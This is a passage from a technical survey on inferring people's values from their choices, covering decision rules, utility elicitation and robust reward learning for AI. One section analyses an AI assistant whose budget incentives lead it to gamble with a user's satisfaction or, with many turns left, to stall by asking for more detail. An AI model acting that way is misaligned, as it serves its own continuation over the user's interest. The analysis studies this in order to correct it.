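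| Method | Target model | People in the group | Did answers move towards the target? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on screen | Total reward | 39 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Figures on screen | Regret | 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training | Total reward | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Total reward | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
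| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| New wording | Total reward | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New wording | Regret | 9 | Slightly, not significant | Yes |

Displaying the figures had a clear effect, but a designer who could do that would already know the reward function. Training people and changing the wording are practical alternatives. Training in regret didn't carry over to a new game, perhaps because the calculation tired people, who reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained in total reward. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers in the new game already fitted the regret model better than trained people's answers fitted the total-reward model.

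In a further test, the van could enter tunnels that sent it to a random place. One question was worded to make people count good and bad luck as well as good decisions. It moved their answers significantly towards the regret model, which ignores luck, but not significantly towards the intended model. A designer who rewords a question therefore has to check how the new wording changes people's answers.

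The groups were small, with nine or ten people in each except where the figures were on screen. The significance tests compared individual answers, although answers from the same person are unlikely to be independent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged the improvement in learned rewards by looking at graphs.

In the failure in the third row, training brought people's answers closer to the model that the learner assumed, but the learner did worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what total-reward answers can identify. The untrained people's answers probably contained information about good decisions that the learner could use even though the model didn't account for it. Removing a mismatch can therefore make values harder to learn if the rule that people adopt reveals less. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking about both total reward and good decisions,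 since the first would show that winning a lottery is better than losing it and the second that buying a ticket is a bad decision.

### Language models as observers

When a language model infers what someone wants, the inference depends on an assumption about how people make decisions, even though no designer chose that assumption. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, compared predictions from several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with a large collection of human choices between gambles. The predicted choices were closer to maximising the average payoff than the choices people actually made.

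The models then inferred preferences from other people's choices. Their conclusions closely matched those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others are rational. The error could therefore be hard to catch, since a person checking a model's inference would probably find it reasonable.

Evidence on newer models is mixed. In Kim, Kovach and colleagues' investment task, GPT-5 in effect assumed expected utility and Claude did not. The investors were simulated, so this doesn't settle whether either model understands how real people choose.

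### Which errors were costly

Assuming the wrong rule did little harm when the learner could still find the best outcome. Consistent biases on Shah and colleagues' grids mostly lowered performance by a few points with an exact planner, and mistaking regret for reward changed performance in about 7% of runs. Performance fell more when the learner inferred a choice the person hadn't made, either by treating a random step as deliberate or by assuming the person had rejected a route that wasn't available or a reward they couldn't see. This suggests that a designer who can't model a person's decision rule exactly should at least allow for noise and find out which options the person considered.

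All of these losses were measured with simulated people. In the experiments with real people, the learner either predicted their choices or tried to recover rewards that the researchers had taught them, so the results show how people pursue a goal in a game for about an hour. None of these experiments measured how well a learner recovers what the participants want for themselves, or whether a person who avoids a shaky tower of cups is equally cautious about money or health.

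## If the utility function is right, does it matter that the AI acts by another rule?

An AI may know a person's utility function exactly and still choose differently from the person, because its designers gave it a different decision rule. Given the utilities of A, B and C, an AI that maximises expected utility chooses A, one that follows maximin chooses B, and one that minimises regret chooses C. How much the person loses depends on the options, and sometimes they lose nothing.

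### When the rules agree

If every option has only one possible outcome, every rule picks the option whose outcome has the highest utility. An AI that buys groceries at fixed prices would therefore make the same choices under any of the four rules. The same holds for sequences of choices in which no action has an uncertain result.

The rules also agree when one option is at least as good as every other in every state. That option has the highest average whatever the probabilities, the highest worst case, and no regret. Maximin can still rate a worse option equal to it, though. For example, maximin rates A, which brings 10 in state 1 and 100 in state 2, equal to a new option that brings 10 and 50. A designer who uses maximin should therefore have the AI discard dominated options first.

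In tasks with several uncertain steps, an AI can also go wrong by ignoring what has already happened. Umar, with his square-root utility, takes €50 over an even chance of €150 if he has nothing, but gambles if he has €1,000. Suppose the two situations are equally likely and an AI must follow the same policy in both. Its best policy is always to take the €50, which lowers Umar's utility by about 0.18 on average. Lazzati and Metelli prove that such a restriction can reduce expected utility by as much as 0.5 in some task, on a scale that runs from 0 to the number of steps.

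### How much the wrong rule can cost

Suppose the person maximises expected utility and the AI follows maximin. Let $a^*$ be the option with the highest expected utility and $a_m$ the one maximin picks. The average of $a_m$ is at least its own worst case, which is at least the worst case of $a^*$, or maximin would not have picked it. The expected utility lost is therefore limited:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a^*)] - \mathbb{E}[u(a_m)] \le \mathbb{E}[u(a^*)] - \min_s u(a^*,s) \le \max_s u(a^*,s) - \min_s u(a^*,s)$$

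The loss is at most the difference between the highest and lowest utilities that the best option can produce. For A, this difference is 90. The middle term of the formula gives a tighter limit of 45, and the actual loss from choosing B is 15.

For minimax regret there is a different limit. Let $a_r$ be the option the AI picks. In any state, $a^*$ is no better than the best option available there, so $a_r$ falls short of $a^*$ by no more than its regret. Averaging over the states gives

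$$\mathbb{E}[u(a^*)] - \mathbb{E}[u(a_r)] \le \max_s \left[\max_b u(b,s) - u(a_r,s)\right]$$

Choosing C at even odds loses 2.5 in expected utility. Whatever the probabilities are, the loss can't exceed 20, which is C's largest regret. It reaches 20 if state 2 is certain, when A brings 100 and C brings 80. In general, an option's largest regret equals the most expected utility that choosing it could lose under any probabilities. Minimax regret therefore suits a designer who knows the person's utilities, wants high expected utility and has no idea of the probabilities.

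Neither limit is a fixed number, and the one for maximin can be very large. Suppose an AI must choose between a sure 1 and a 99% chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing. An AI using maximin takes the sure 1 and gives up 989 in expected utility. If the prize were a million, it would give up 989,999. An AI using minimax regret takes the gamble, because refusing it could mean missing out on 999 and accepting it risks only 1. It would also gamble if the chance of winning were one in 10,000, but it would then lose only 0.9 in expected utility.

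Minimax regret can lose a lot of expected utility when each option is very good in one state and very bad in another. Suppose one option brings 1,000 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and another brings the reverse. The rule ranks them equally, but if state 1 is nearly certain, choosing the second option loses nearly 1,000 in expectation. An AI that ignores the odds can reduce its largest possible expected loss only by tossing a coin, which halves it.

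An AI that uses maxmin expected utility can limit how much it loses through caution by narrowing its range of probabilities. If the range includes the true probability, then by the same reasoning as for maximin, the loss is at most the gap between the true average of $a^*$ and its lowest average over the range. If the range for the chance of state 1 is 0.4 to 0.6, A's lowest average is 46, so the loss at even odds is at most 9. The actual loss from taking C is again 2.5.

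All these figures measure loss by averaging, which a person who follows another rule might not accept. The next table measures loss by each person's own rule, at even odds. The maximin person's loss is the drop in guaranteed utility, and the minimax-regret person's loss is the rise in the largest regret.

| The AI takes | Expected-utility person loses | Maximin person loses | Minimax-regret person loses |
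|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 2.5 | 15 | 0 |

A maximin person's loss has no general limit either. If the 99% gamble gave $-10{,}000$ instead of nothing when it failed, its expected utility would still be 890. An AI that maximises expected utility would take it, and the person's guaranteed utility would fall from 1 to $-10{,}000$.

### When the acting rule needs what the choices hid

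The limits assume that the AI knows the utilities exactly. An AI that learns from human choices can't distinguish between utility functions that would lead the human to make the same choices, but its own decision rule may lead it to act differently depending on which one it uses.

Suppose a person maximises expected utility, and the learner has correctly inferred everything that their choices reveal. As before, those choices can't show whether every utility in state 1 should be 100 higher. Adding 100 changes the worst cases from 10, 40 and 25 to 100, 40 and 80, so an AI that follows maximin takes B with the original utilities and A with the new ones. If the new utilities are true but the AI uses the original ones, it takes B, which guarantees 40, although A guarantees 100 and has a higher average.

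An AI that minimises maximum regret could use either version safely, since the constant doesn't affect regrets. Utilities learned from someone who maximises expected utility are therefore good enough for an AI that uses minimax regret. The reverse also holds, as long as the AI gets its probabilities from somewhere else.

Learning from a maximin person causes the opposite problem. Treat the numbers in the A, B, C table as payoffs $x$ whose utilities are unknown. The utility functions $x$ and $-1/x$ both rise as the payoff rises, so they fit all the same maximin choices when each option brings a definite payoff in each state. They give different averages:

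| Option | Payoffs | Average of $x$ | Average of $-1/x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or 100 | **55** | −0.055 |
| B | 40 | 40 | **−0.025** |
| C | 25 or 80 | 52.5 | −0.02625 |

An AI that maximises expected utility picks A if it uses $x$ and B if it uses $-1/x$. Under $-1/x$, A is only as good as a sure payoff of about 18, because the possibility of getting 10 outweighs that of getting 100. If $-1/x$ is the true function and the AI uses $x$, it loses a third of the utility difference between the worst and best payoffs. The reverse mistake loses a sixth. More maximin choices of this kind would not help the AI decide which function to use.

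### Measuring utility whatever the rule

Decision analysts, who help clients make difficult choices, faced a version of this problem long before AI researchers did. They wanted to use expected utility to advise clients, but had to measure the utilities of people who didn't follow it. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed the trade-off method, a way to measure utility that works under several decision rules.

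The analyst picks an uncertain event, such as a candidate winning an election, and two reference payoffs, $r$ and a larger one $R$. The client compares two gambles. One pays $x_0$ if the event happens and $R$ if it doesn't. The other pays $x_1$ if the event happens and only $r$ if it doesn't. The analyst raises $x_1$ until the client is indifferent, and then repeats the question with $x_1$ in place of $x_0$ to find $x_2$. If the client maximises expected utility and gives the event probability $p$, the two answers imply

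$$p\,[u(x_1)-u(x_0)] = (1-p)\,[u(R)-u(r)]$$
$$p\,[u(x_2)-u(x_1)] = (1-p)\,[u(R)-u(r)]$$

The right-hand sides are the same, so $u(x_2)-u(x_1) = u(x_1)-u(x_0)$. The analyst has found two equal steps in utility without knowing $p$, and can find as many more as needed in the same way. The method requires only that $p$ is above zero and stays the same.

The method also works if the client distorts probabilities, because the distorted weight replaces $p$ in both equations and cancels in the same way. In theories where the weight depends on whether an outcome is the better or the worse of the two, the analyst must keep that order the same in every question, for example by choosing reference payoffs below $x_0$.

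The method can therefore distinguish Umar from Paula, who squares probabilities, whereas gambles between a prize and nothing could not. Suppose the event has an even chance, the reference payoffs are 1 and 9, and $x_0$ is 16. Umar answers 36, 64 and 100, and Paula answers 40, 64 and 88. Umar's steps widen from 20 to 28 to 36, as they should for a square-root utility. Paula's steps are all 24, which shows that her utility is proportional to money. Her distorted probabilities make each step larger than the 8 that someone who simply averaged money would need, but they keep the steps equal.

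The psychological regret theory of Bell, Loomes and Sugden seems harder to accommodate. It even allows a person to prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, show that the trade-off method still works. In this theory a person applies an increasing function $Q$ to each difference in utility, so that large differences can count for more than their size. The two answers then give

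$$Q\big(u(x_1)-u(x_0)\big) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,Q\big(u(R)-u(r)\big) = Q\big(u(x_2)-u(x_1)\big)$$

and since $Q$ always increases, the two steps must be equal. With the utilities in hand, the analyst can measure $Q$ too. Bleichrodt and colleagues did this with 55 students in Barcelona and found that they were disproportionately averse to large regrets. A second measurement with different amounts and probabilities gave similar results.

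The method also works for Savage's minimax regret. When only the two gambles are on offer, the largest regret of one is $u(R)-u(r)$ and the largest regret of the other is $u(x_1)-u(x_0)$. The client is indifferent when these are equal, so every step in the sequence equals $u(R)-u(r)$. The method works for maxmin expected utility too if the client's lowest probability for the event is above zero, because the same probability gives the lowest expected utility in every question.

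The method fails with a strict maximin client. If both reference payoffs are below $x_0$, the gamble with $r$ has the lower worst case, so the client refuses it however large $x_1$ becomes. If both are above $x_1$, the worst cases are $x_0$ and $x_1$, and the client is indifferent only when these are equally good. The sequence never starts, because the method needs the better outcome to have a weight above zero and a maximin client gives it none.

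An analyst shouldn't take every such refusal as proof of maximin. In one of Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, participants imagined choosing between two operations without knowing which of two diseases they had. In the last question, four of them could not name a number of years that would make them indifferent. Wakker and Deneffe attributed this to the limited length of human life, since no realistic number of extra years was enough.

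For the 41 participants included in the analysis, the average sequence was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. Going from 23.1 to 31.5 years was therefore worth about as much as going from 6 to 11.3. Twenty participants also answered the older kind of question, naming the chance of the best outcome that would make a gamble as good as a sure outcome. A person who maximises expected utility should find a 25% chance of $x_4$, and otherwise $x_0$, as good as a sure $x_1$. On average, these participants required a 53.5% chance.

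An AI that inferred utilities from the older questions would be far more cautious on their behalf. It would choose a sure $x_1$ over an even chance of $x_4$ or $x_0$, while an AI with the trade-off utilities would accept the gamble. Wakker and Deneffe also ran the experiment with money and found that utility curved about as much for money as for years of life. People were more cautious about years of life mainly because they departed further from expected utility. If that is right, a learner that assumes expected utility would mistake this change of decision rule for a difference in values.

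In the trade-off method, each question depends on the previous answer, so errors accumulate. If they are independent and equally large, the error in the ninth value is about three times that in the first. Some people may also simplify the task by adding the same amount every time, which would make their utility look proportional to money. Of the 81 participants, 16 gave answers of this form. A learner that only watches behaviour can't use the method, because it can't ask the questions.

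The method also doesn't supply the constants that maximin needs. If the value of an outcome depends on the state, the method still measures steps correctly, but only within one state, so it can't compare an outcome in a drought with one in a wet year.

### Measuring by one rule and advising by another

In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) point out that decision analysts traditionally assume expected utility both to infer a client's utilities and to recommend a choice. Bleichrodt and colleagues keep expected utility for the recommendation but use prospect theory for the inference. Prospect theory accounts for distorted probabilities and for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

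Consider a patient who is indifferent between living with a chronic condition and a treatment that brings full health with probability $p$ and death otherwise. Set the utility of death to 0, that of full health to 1 and that of the condition to $U$. Expected utility implies that $U = p$. In prospect theory, the patient sees full health as a gain of $1-U$ and death as a loss of $U$. If $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the weights the patient gives to the probabilities of gains and losses, and $\lambda$ measures loss aversion, indifference means that

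$$w^+(p)\,(1-U) = \lambda\,w^-(1-p)\,U, \qquad\text{so}\qquad U = \frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p)+\lambda\,w^-(1-p)}$$

*QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) gives the 2001 paper's correction in this form. For a patient who is indifferent when $p$ is 90%, the correction lowers the utility of living with the condition from 0.90 to about 0.65. This calculation uses the best-known estimates of the weights, by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which give $w^+(0.9) \approx 0.71$ and $w^-(0.1) \approx 0.17$, with $\lambda = 2.25$.

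An adviser that maximises expected utility would then recommend a treatment with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. The patient, who asked for at least a 90% chance of full health, would refuse it. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker would prefer to discuss such a conflict with the client, and propose using the corrected utilities when that isn't possible. Using them means treating loss aversion as a bias in the answers, a judgement the formula can't justify.

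The evidence for the correction is that it makes different methods agree. In the 2001 experiment, it removed the discrepancy between two standard methods. Such discrepancies can be large. In 2005 Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Jose Maria Abellan-Perpiñan, assuming expected utility, found that the utility of a single health state varied from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on how they measured it. Lipman and colleagues measured loss aversion and probability weighting separately for each of 99 students, and correcting for them eliminated a gap between two ways of valuing health.

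Agreement doesn't prove that the corrected figures are the person's true utilities, and the improvement has limits. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007) compared five methods and found that prospect theory helped when one option was certain, but not when both were risky. They also note that loss aversion and probability weighting vary widely between people. An AI that used typical values for everyone could therefore overcorrect for some people and undercorrect for others.

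### How current AI agents treat risk

So far the designers have chosen the AI's acting rule, but in an agent built on a language model, the rule may be a by-product of training. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five standard tests of risk attitude, repeating each question 100 times. Many models were risk averse, but some were risk neutral or sought risk. When the models rated their own willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, their average ratings ranged from 0 to 8.11.

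In one test, a model had \$10 and could stake any part of it on a bet with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake. Each dollar staked gains 15.5 cents on average, so an agent that maximises average payoff should stake all \$10. A maximin agent should stake nothing. If utility is proportional to money, a minimax-regret agent should stake about \$7.14, where the regret from losing the bet equals the regret from winning it and not having staked more. Some models always staked everything, and others staked nothing or very little. The stake alone doesn't identify the rule, because an expected-utility agent with a curved utility function could also stake an amount in between.

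The models' risk attitudes were fairly stable when the stakes rose tenfold or a hundredfold, but models from the same family could differ sharply. So a company that has checked how one model handles risk may find that an update handles it differently.

Ouyang and colleagues then trained five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, on a small set of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The training made the models more risk averse. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk, and the models remained cautious even when prompted to seek risk. When the models predicted companies' investment from transcripts of calls with investors, light or moderate training sometimes improved the predictions, but heavier training made them too low.

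These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for newer ones. The models also mostly chose for themselves, with an imaginary endowment, rather than for a person whose utilities they knew. Still, training meant to make a model safer can evidently change how it handles risk, and describing a person's risk attitude in the prompt may not reverse the change.

An agent's circumstances can have a similar effect even if it maximises the right reward function. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must stop when a budget runs out. In the paper's example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied. A satisfied reaction adds 10 to the user's satisfaction, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. If the total falls to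 zero, the user ends the conversation.

The assistant has one reply left and the total is 10. The conversation ends at zero, so the assistant counts any loss as at most 10.

| Reply | Possible reactions | True average | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | **7** | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | **9** |

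The assistant gives the extremely detailed answer, and the user loses 2.5 on average. The assistant appears to be gambling, although it is maximising expected reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues compare this to limited liability. A trading agent stops receiving rewards when its company goes bankrupt, but the people who deployed it may still be liable for the debts.

With many replies left, the same kind of agent can become too cautious. Suppose the rest of the conversation is worth 200 to the assistant if it continues. The extremely detailed answer carries a 5% risk of ending the conversation, so it is now worth $9 + 0.95 \times 200 = 199$. The moderate answer, with its 10% risk, is worth $8 + 0.9 \times 200 = 188$. Asking for more detail carries no risk and is worth 201, so the assistant asks. If the user could start a new conversation and lose nothing, the moderate answer would be better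 for them by 6. Penalizing the assistant for the full loss would correct its gamble on the last reply but not this excess caution, which comes from the value it places on continuing.

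## Does a cautious decision rule protect against having learned the wrong values?

A person's behaviour is usually consistent with many reward functions. An AI learning from that behaviour can look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them, instead of acting on the most likely one. This kind of caution addresses uncertainty about what the person values rather than about what will happen.

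In the motorway example, one driver receives 9 whether on time or late, and the other receives 10 when on time and −90 when late. A side road gives either driver 8. Because the AI knows the odds of a delay, it can average over delays and guard against the worst case only over the two reward functions. If the risk of delay is 4%, the motorway averages 9 for the first driver and 6 for the second, so the AI takes the side road. At 0.5%, the averages are 9 and 9.5, so it takes the motorway. An AI that also guarded against the worst case over delays would value the motorway at −90 and avoid it however small the risk.

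If $J(\pi,R)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidates, the AI solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}} J(\pi,R)$$

In *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which is about the reward, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment. Their method is cautious only about epistemic uncertainty and is not designed to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

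### A game against the least favourable reward

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a game. The AI picks a policy, and an imaginary opponent picks the reward function that makes the AI look worst next to the person it has watched. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and safety. The weights $w$ are unknown, but none is negative and they add up to 1. If $\mu(\pi)$ lists the discounted total of each feature under a policy and $\mu_E$ lists the person's totals, the value of the game is

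$$v^* = \max_\pi \min_w \left[w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E\right]$$

Suppose the person's totals are 6 for speed and 2 for safety, and the AI finds a policy with totals of 7 and 5. The AI does better by at least 1, whatever the weights. The game value $v^*$ is never negative, because the AI could always match the person's totals. Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough demonstrations and computation, the AI's average return under the true reward is at least the person's average return plus $v^*$, minus a small error.

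In a driving simulation, one demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The AI drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. Another demonstrator drove slowly, aimed for other cars and left the road. The AI drove at medium speed, stayed on the road and didn't aim for other cars. An older method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which matches the demonstrator's totals, reproduced both demonstrators' collision rates.

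The guarantee doesn't depend on how the person chose, so it holds for someone who follows maximin. But it concerns average return, so for such a person it covers the welfare standard but not the choice standard. It also holds only if the designer listed the right features with the right signs. If the second demonstrator actually enjoyed collisions, the AI's careful driving served them badly.

### Comparing each policy with the best alternative

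A policy can have a poor worst case simply because one candidate reward function is stingy with every policy. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, therefore use minimax regret, with candidate reward functions in place of states of the world:

$$\min_\pi \max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \left[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi',R) - J(\pi,R)\right]$$

If the solution's largest regret is $\delta$, no other policy can beat it by more than $\delta$ under any candidate utility function. This resembles the bound for a known utility function and unknown probabilities, but here the person's values are unknown.

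Regan and Boutilier use the same calculation to decide what to ask the person. The AI asks whether the reward for some action in some state is at least a given number, and the answer halves the possible range for that reward. It chooses rewards that are still uncertain and that would often be collected by its own policy or by the policy that could outperform it the most. In random tasks with 50 unknown rewards, the AI found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average and could prove a policy optimal after fewer than 100. About 68% of the original uncertainty remained at the end, in rewards that made no difference to the decision.

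Maximin was worse than regret for choosing which questions to ask. In a task of allocating computing resources, the regret-based AI asked about 12% of the 900 state–action pairs, and the maximin-based AI asked about 68%. In the random tasks, after the earliest questions, the regret-based policies even had better worst-case returns than the maximin ones, because the answers the regret-based AI received had ruled out more of the bad possibilities that mattered.

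### Planning with probabilities over rewards

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies caution to reward functions that people write down. In its example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, and none of her test maps contain it. The robot treats her reward function as evidence about what she wants, assuming that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. Any reward for lava would have produced the same behaviour on her maps, so the robot remains uncertain about lava. It samples reward functions from its posterior distribution, which gives their probabilities given the evidence, and plans for the worst of the sample.

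On new maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took Alice's reward literally, even when its sensors had no category for lava and it had to work from raw observations. The task was much harder when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

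They also had to choose whether the worst case would be a single reward function for the whole route or a different one at each step. The step-by-step version worked better, probably because each sampled reward function then had to capture the worst case for only one type of terrain. But it also guards against combinations of rewards that no single person could hold. Regan and Boutilier reject its use in minimax regret because they think it gives the imaginary opponent too much power.

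Brown and colleagues consider planning for the worst case too conservative, and give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway. They balance the average against the bad tail:

$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[J(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\text{CVaR}_\alpha[J(\pi,R)]$$

CVaR is conditional value at risk, here the average over the worst candidates. With $\alpha = 0.95$, these are the worst 5% by probability. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary averaging, and lower values give more weight to the worst candidates.

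In one test, an AI decided when to replace parts in an ageing machine. It was unsure of the cost of doing nothing, which was low on average but might be very high for an old machine. With $\lambda = 1$ it never replaced anything. With $\lambda = 0$ it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Intermediate values slightly lowered the average return but greatly improved returns in the worst cases. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous movements and to environments whose dynamics the AI doesn't know.

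A newer approach starts from a rough reward function, or proxy, and a trusted reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every reward function that has a given correlation $r$ with the proxy in the situations the reference policy visits. They prove that if the true reward $R$ is one of these, then

$$J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R) \ge r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

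Here $m$ is the policy's average proxy reward, $\chi^2$ measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's, and both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. With $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.2. At a correlation of 0.6, the policy could be 0.2 worse than the reference.

In five simulated environments, this method had better worst-case returns than an earlier method that only penalised departures from the reference policy. The theorem excludes any policy that does something the reference policy never does, because the correlation places no limit on how bad such an action might be.

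### Rewards need a zero point and a unit

All these methods compare numbers from different reward functions. Suppose policy $a$ has an average return of 10 under one candidate, $R_1$, and 0 under another, $R_2$, while policy $b$ has average returns of 4 and 3. The table shows what happens when $R_2$ changes in ways that preserve its ranking of policies.

| Version of $R_2$ | Returns of $a$ under $R_1$, $R_2$ | Returns of $b$ under $R_1$, $R_2$ | Maximin | Minimax regret | Average at even odds |
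|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, 0 | 4, 3 | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| 10 added to every return | 10, 10 | 4, 13 | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| Every return tripled | 10, 0 | 4, 9 | $b$ | $b$ | $b$ |

Someone who always takes the best policy behaves identically under all three versions of $R_2$, so observing them can't show which row is right. Maximin depends on the zero point of each reward function. Minimax regret doesn't, because the added 10 cancels in the subtraction, but it does depend on scale. Tripling $R_2$ raises $a$'s largest regret from 3 to 9 while $b$'s stays at 6, so the choice switches from $a$ to $b$. If the AI can toss a weighted coin, the change is less abrupt but still arbitrary, since it takes $a$ two times in three with the original $R_2$ and two times in five with the tripled one.

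Averaging over the candidates also requires a common unit, so Brown and colleagues' compromise has the same problem at every value of $\lambda$. With the original $R_2$ and even odds, their AI picks $a$ if $\lambda$ is above two thirds and $b$ if it is below.

If the AI knew $\beta$, it could use the noise in a Boltzmann-rational person's choices to set the unit of reward. An error in $\beta$ that varies between reward functions can change the decision of an AI that weighs several of them, though it is harmless to a learner that settles on one.

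Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed the problem with the zero point and concluded that "Rewards need a reference point." If returns are measured relative to $b$, then $b$ scores 0 under both candidates and $a$ scores 6 and −3, so maximin picks $b$. If they are measured relative to $a$, then $a$ scores 0 under both and $b$ scores −6 and 3, so maximin picks $a$. Maximin picks the reference policy unless the other policy is better under every candidate.

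They tried three reference points. A robot that measures rewards relative to its starting position tends to stay put when unsure. One that measures them relative to its behaviour in training tends to repeat that behaviour. The third option adjusts for how much reward is available overall. Training behaviour worked best as the reference point in their experiments. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, and expect the best choice to vary from case to case.

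Brown and colleagues' second test shows how much the reference point can matter. A demonstrator moved through white squares and avoided red ones, without showing how bad red was. Two versions of the AI then used the same posterior and were as cautious as the method allows. The version that guarded against low total return took a shortcut through a red square, because the white squares on the longer route might also be penalized. The version that guarded against doing worse than the demonstrator avoided red altogether.

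The methods make the following choices, sometimes without presenting them as assumptions about values.

| Method | Zero point | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire | The person's own return | Feature weights add up to 1 |
| Regan and Boutilier | The best available return | The scale on which the person answers |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | One of three reference points | Set by the prior over rewards |
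| Brown and colleagues | None, or the demonstrator's return | Set by the prior over rewards |
| Liu, Sun and Zheng | The reference policy's return | Standard deviation under the reference policy |

Liu, Sun and Zheng note that the particular mean and standard deviation they fix don't affect the best policy, which is true as long as every candidate has the same ones. But giving all candidates the same standard deviation is a substantive choice, because it treats a person who cares intensely about the outcome the same as one who hardly cares. In the table of $a$ and $b$, suppose the reference policy takes each half the time. Dividing by the standard deviations makes the gap between $a$ and $b$ equal to 2 under both candidates, so minimax regret ranks the two policies equally.

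In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) replace each group of reward functions that differ only by potential shaping with a single representative. This leaves the imaginary opponent fewer irrelevant changes to try, and in their experiments it led to higher returns and faster training. Their proof that this replacement doesn't change the worst-case value relies on the convention that shaping adds nothing to the total return.

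An example from the paper shows how the convention affects maximin's choice. Suppose two actions lead to the same place, nothing of value happens afterwards, and each action could bring any reward between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the rewards affects behaviour. With the original rewards, maximin is indifferent between the actions. If the representative sets the second reward to 0, maximin takes the second action, because the first action's reward could be −1. If the representative instead centres the two rewards on 0, maximin chooses by tossing a fair coin.

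A designer could choose a unit by setting the difference between two outcomes, such as gaining £10 and gaining nothing, to 1 under every candidate. This works well if the candidates disagree only about things other than money. But if one candidate describes a person who is nearly indifferent to money, everything else that person cares about becomes enormous on the common scale. The worst-case guarantees are valid under any of these conventions, but the conventions lead to different policies, and the data don't show which one to use.

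### When the true reward is missing from the set

Every guarantee so far assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates. A wrong assumption about the person's decision rule can exclude it. For example, the learner that misread the maximin chooser's preference for a sure 40 placed $u(40)$ between 0.5 and 1, on a scale where $u(10) = 0$ and $u(100) = 1$. The true value was one third, which is outside that range.

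Suppose this AI must choose between the sure outcome and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome. It uses minimax regret over all the values of $u(40)$ that it considers possible. At the lowest of these values, 0.5, refusing the gamble loses 0.1 in average utility. At the highest, 1, accepting loses 0.4. The AI therefore refuses, apparently guaranteed to lose no more than 0.1, but it actually loses about 0.27.

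The learner could widen the set by allowing for several decision rules. $u(40)$ could be as low as 0.4 if the person might follow maxmin expected utility with probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, and as low as 0 if they might follow maximin.

| Rules the AI allows for | Range of $u(40)$ | AI's choice | Guaranteed limit on loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.5 to 1 | Sure outcome | 0.1 | 0.27 |
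| Also maxmin expected utility | 0.4 to 1 | Sure outcome | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| Also maximin | 0 to 1 | Gamble | 0.4 | 0 |

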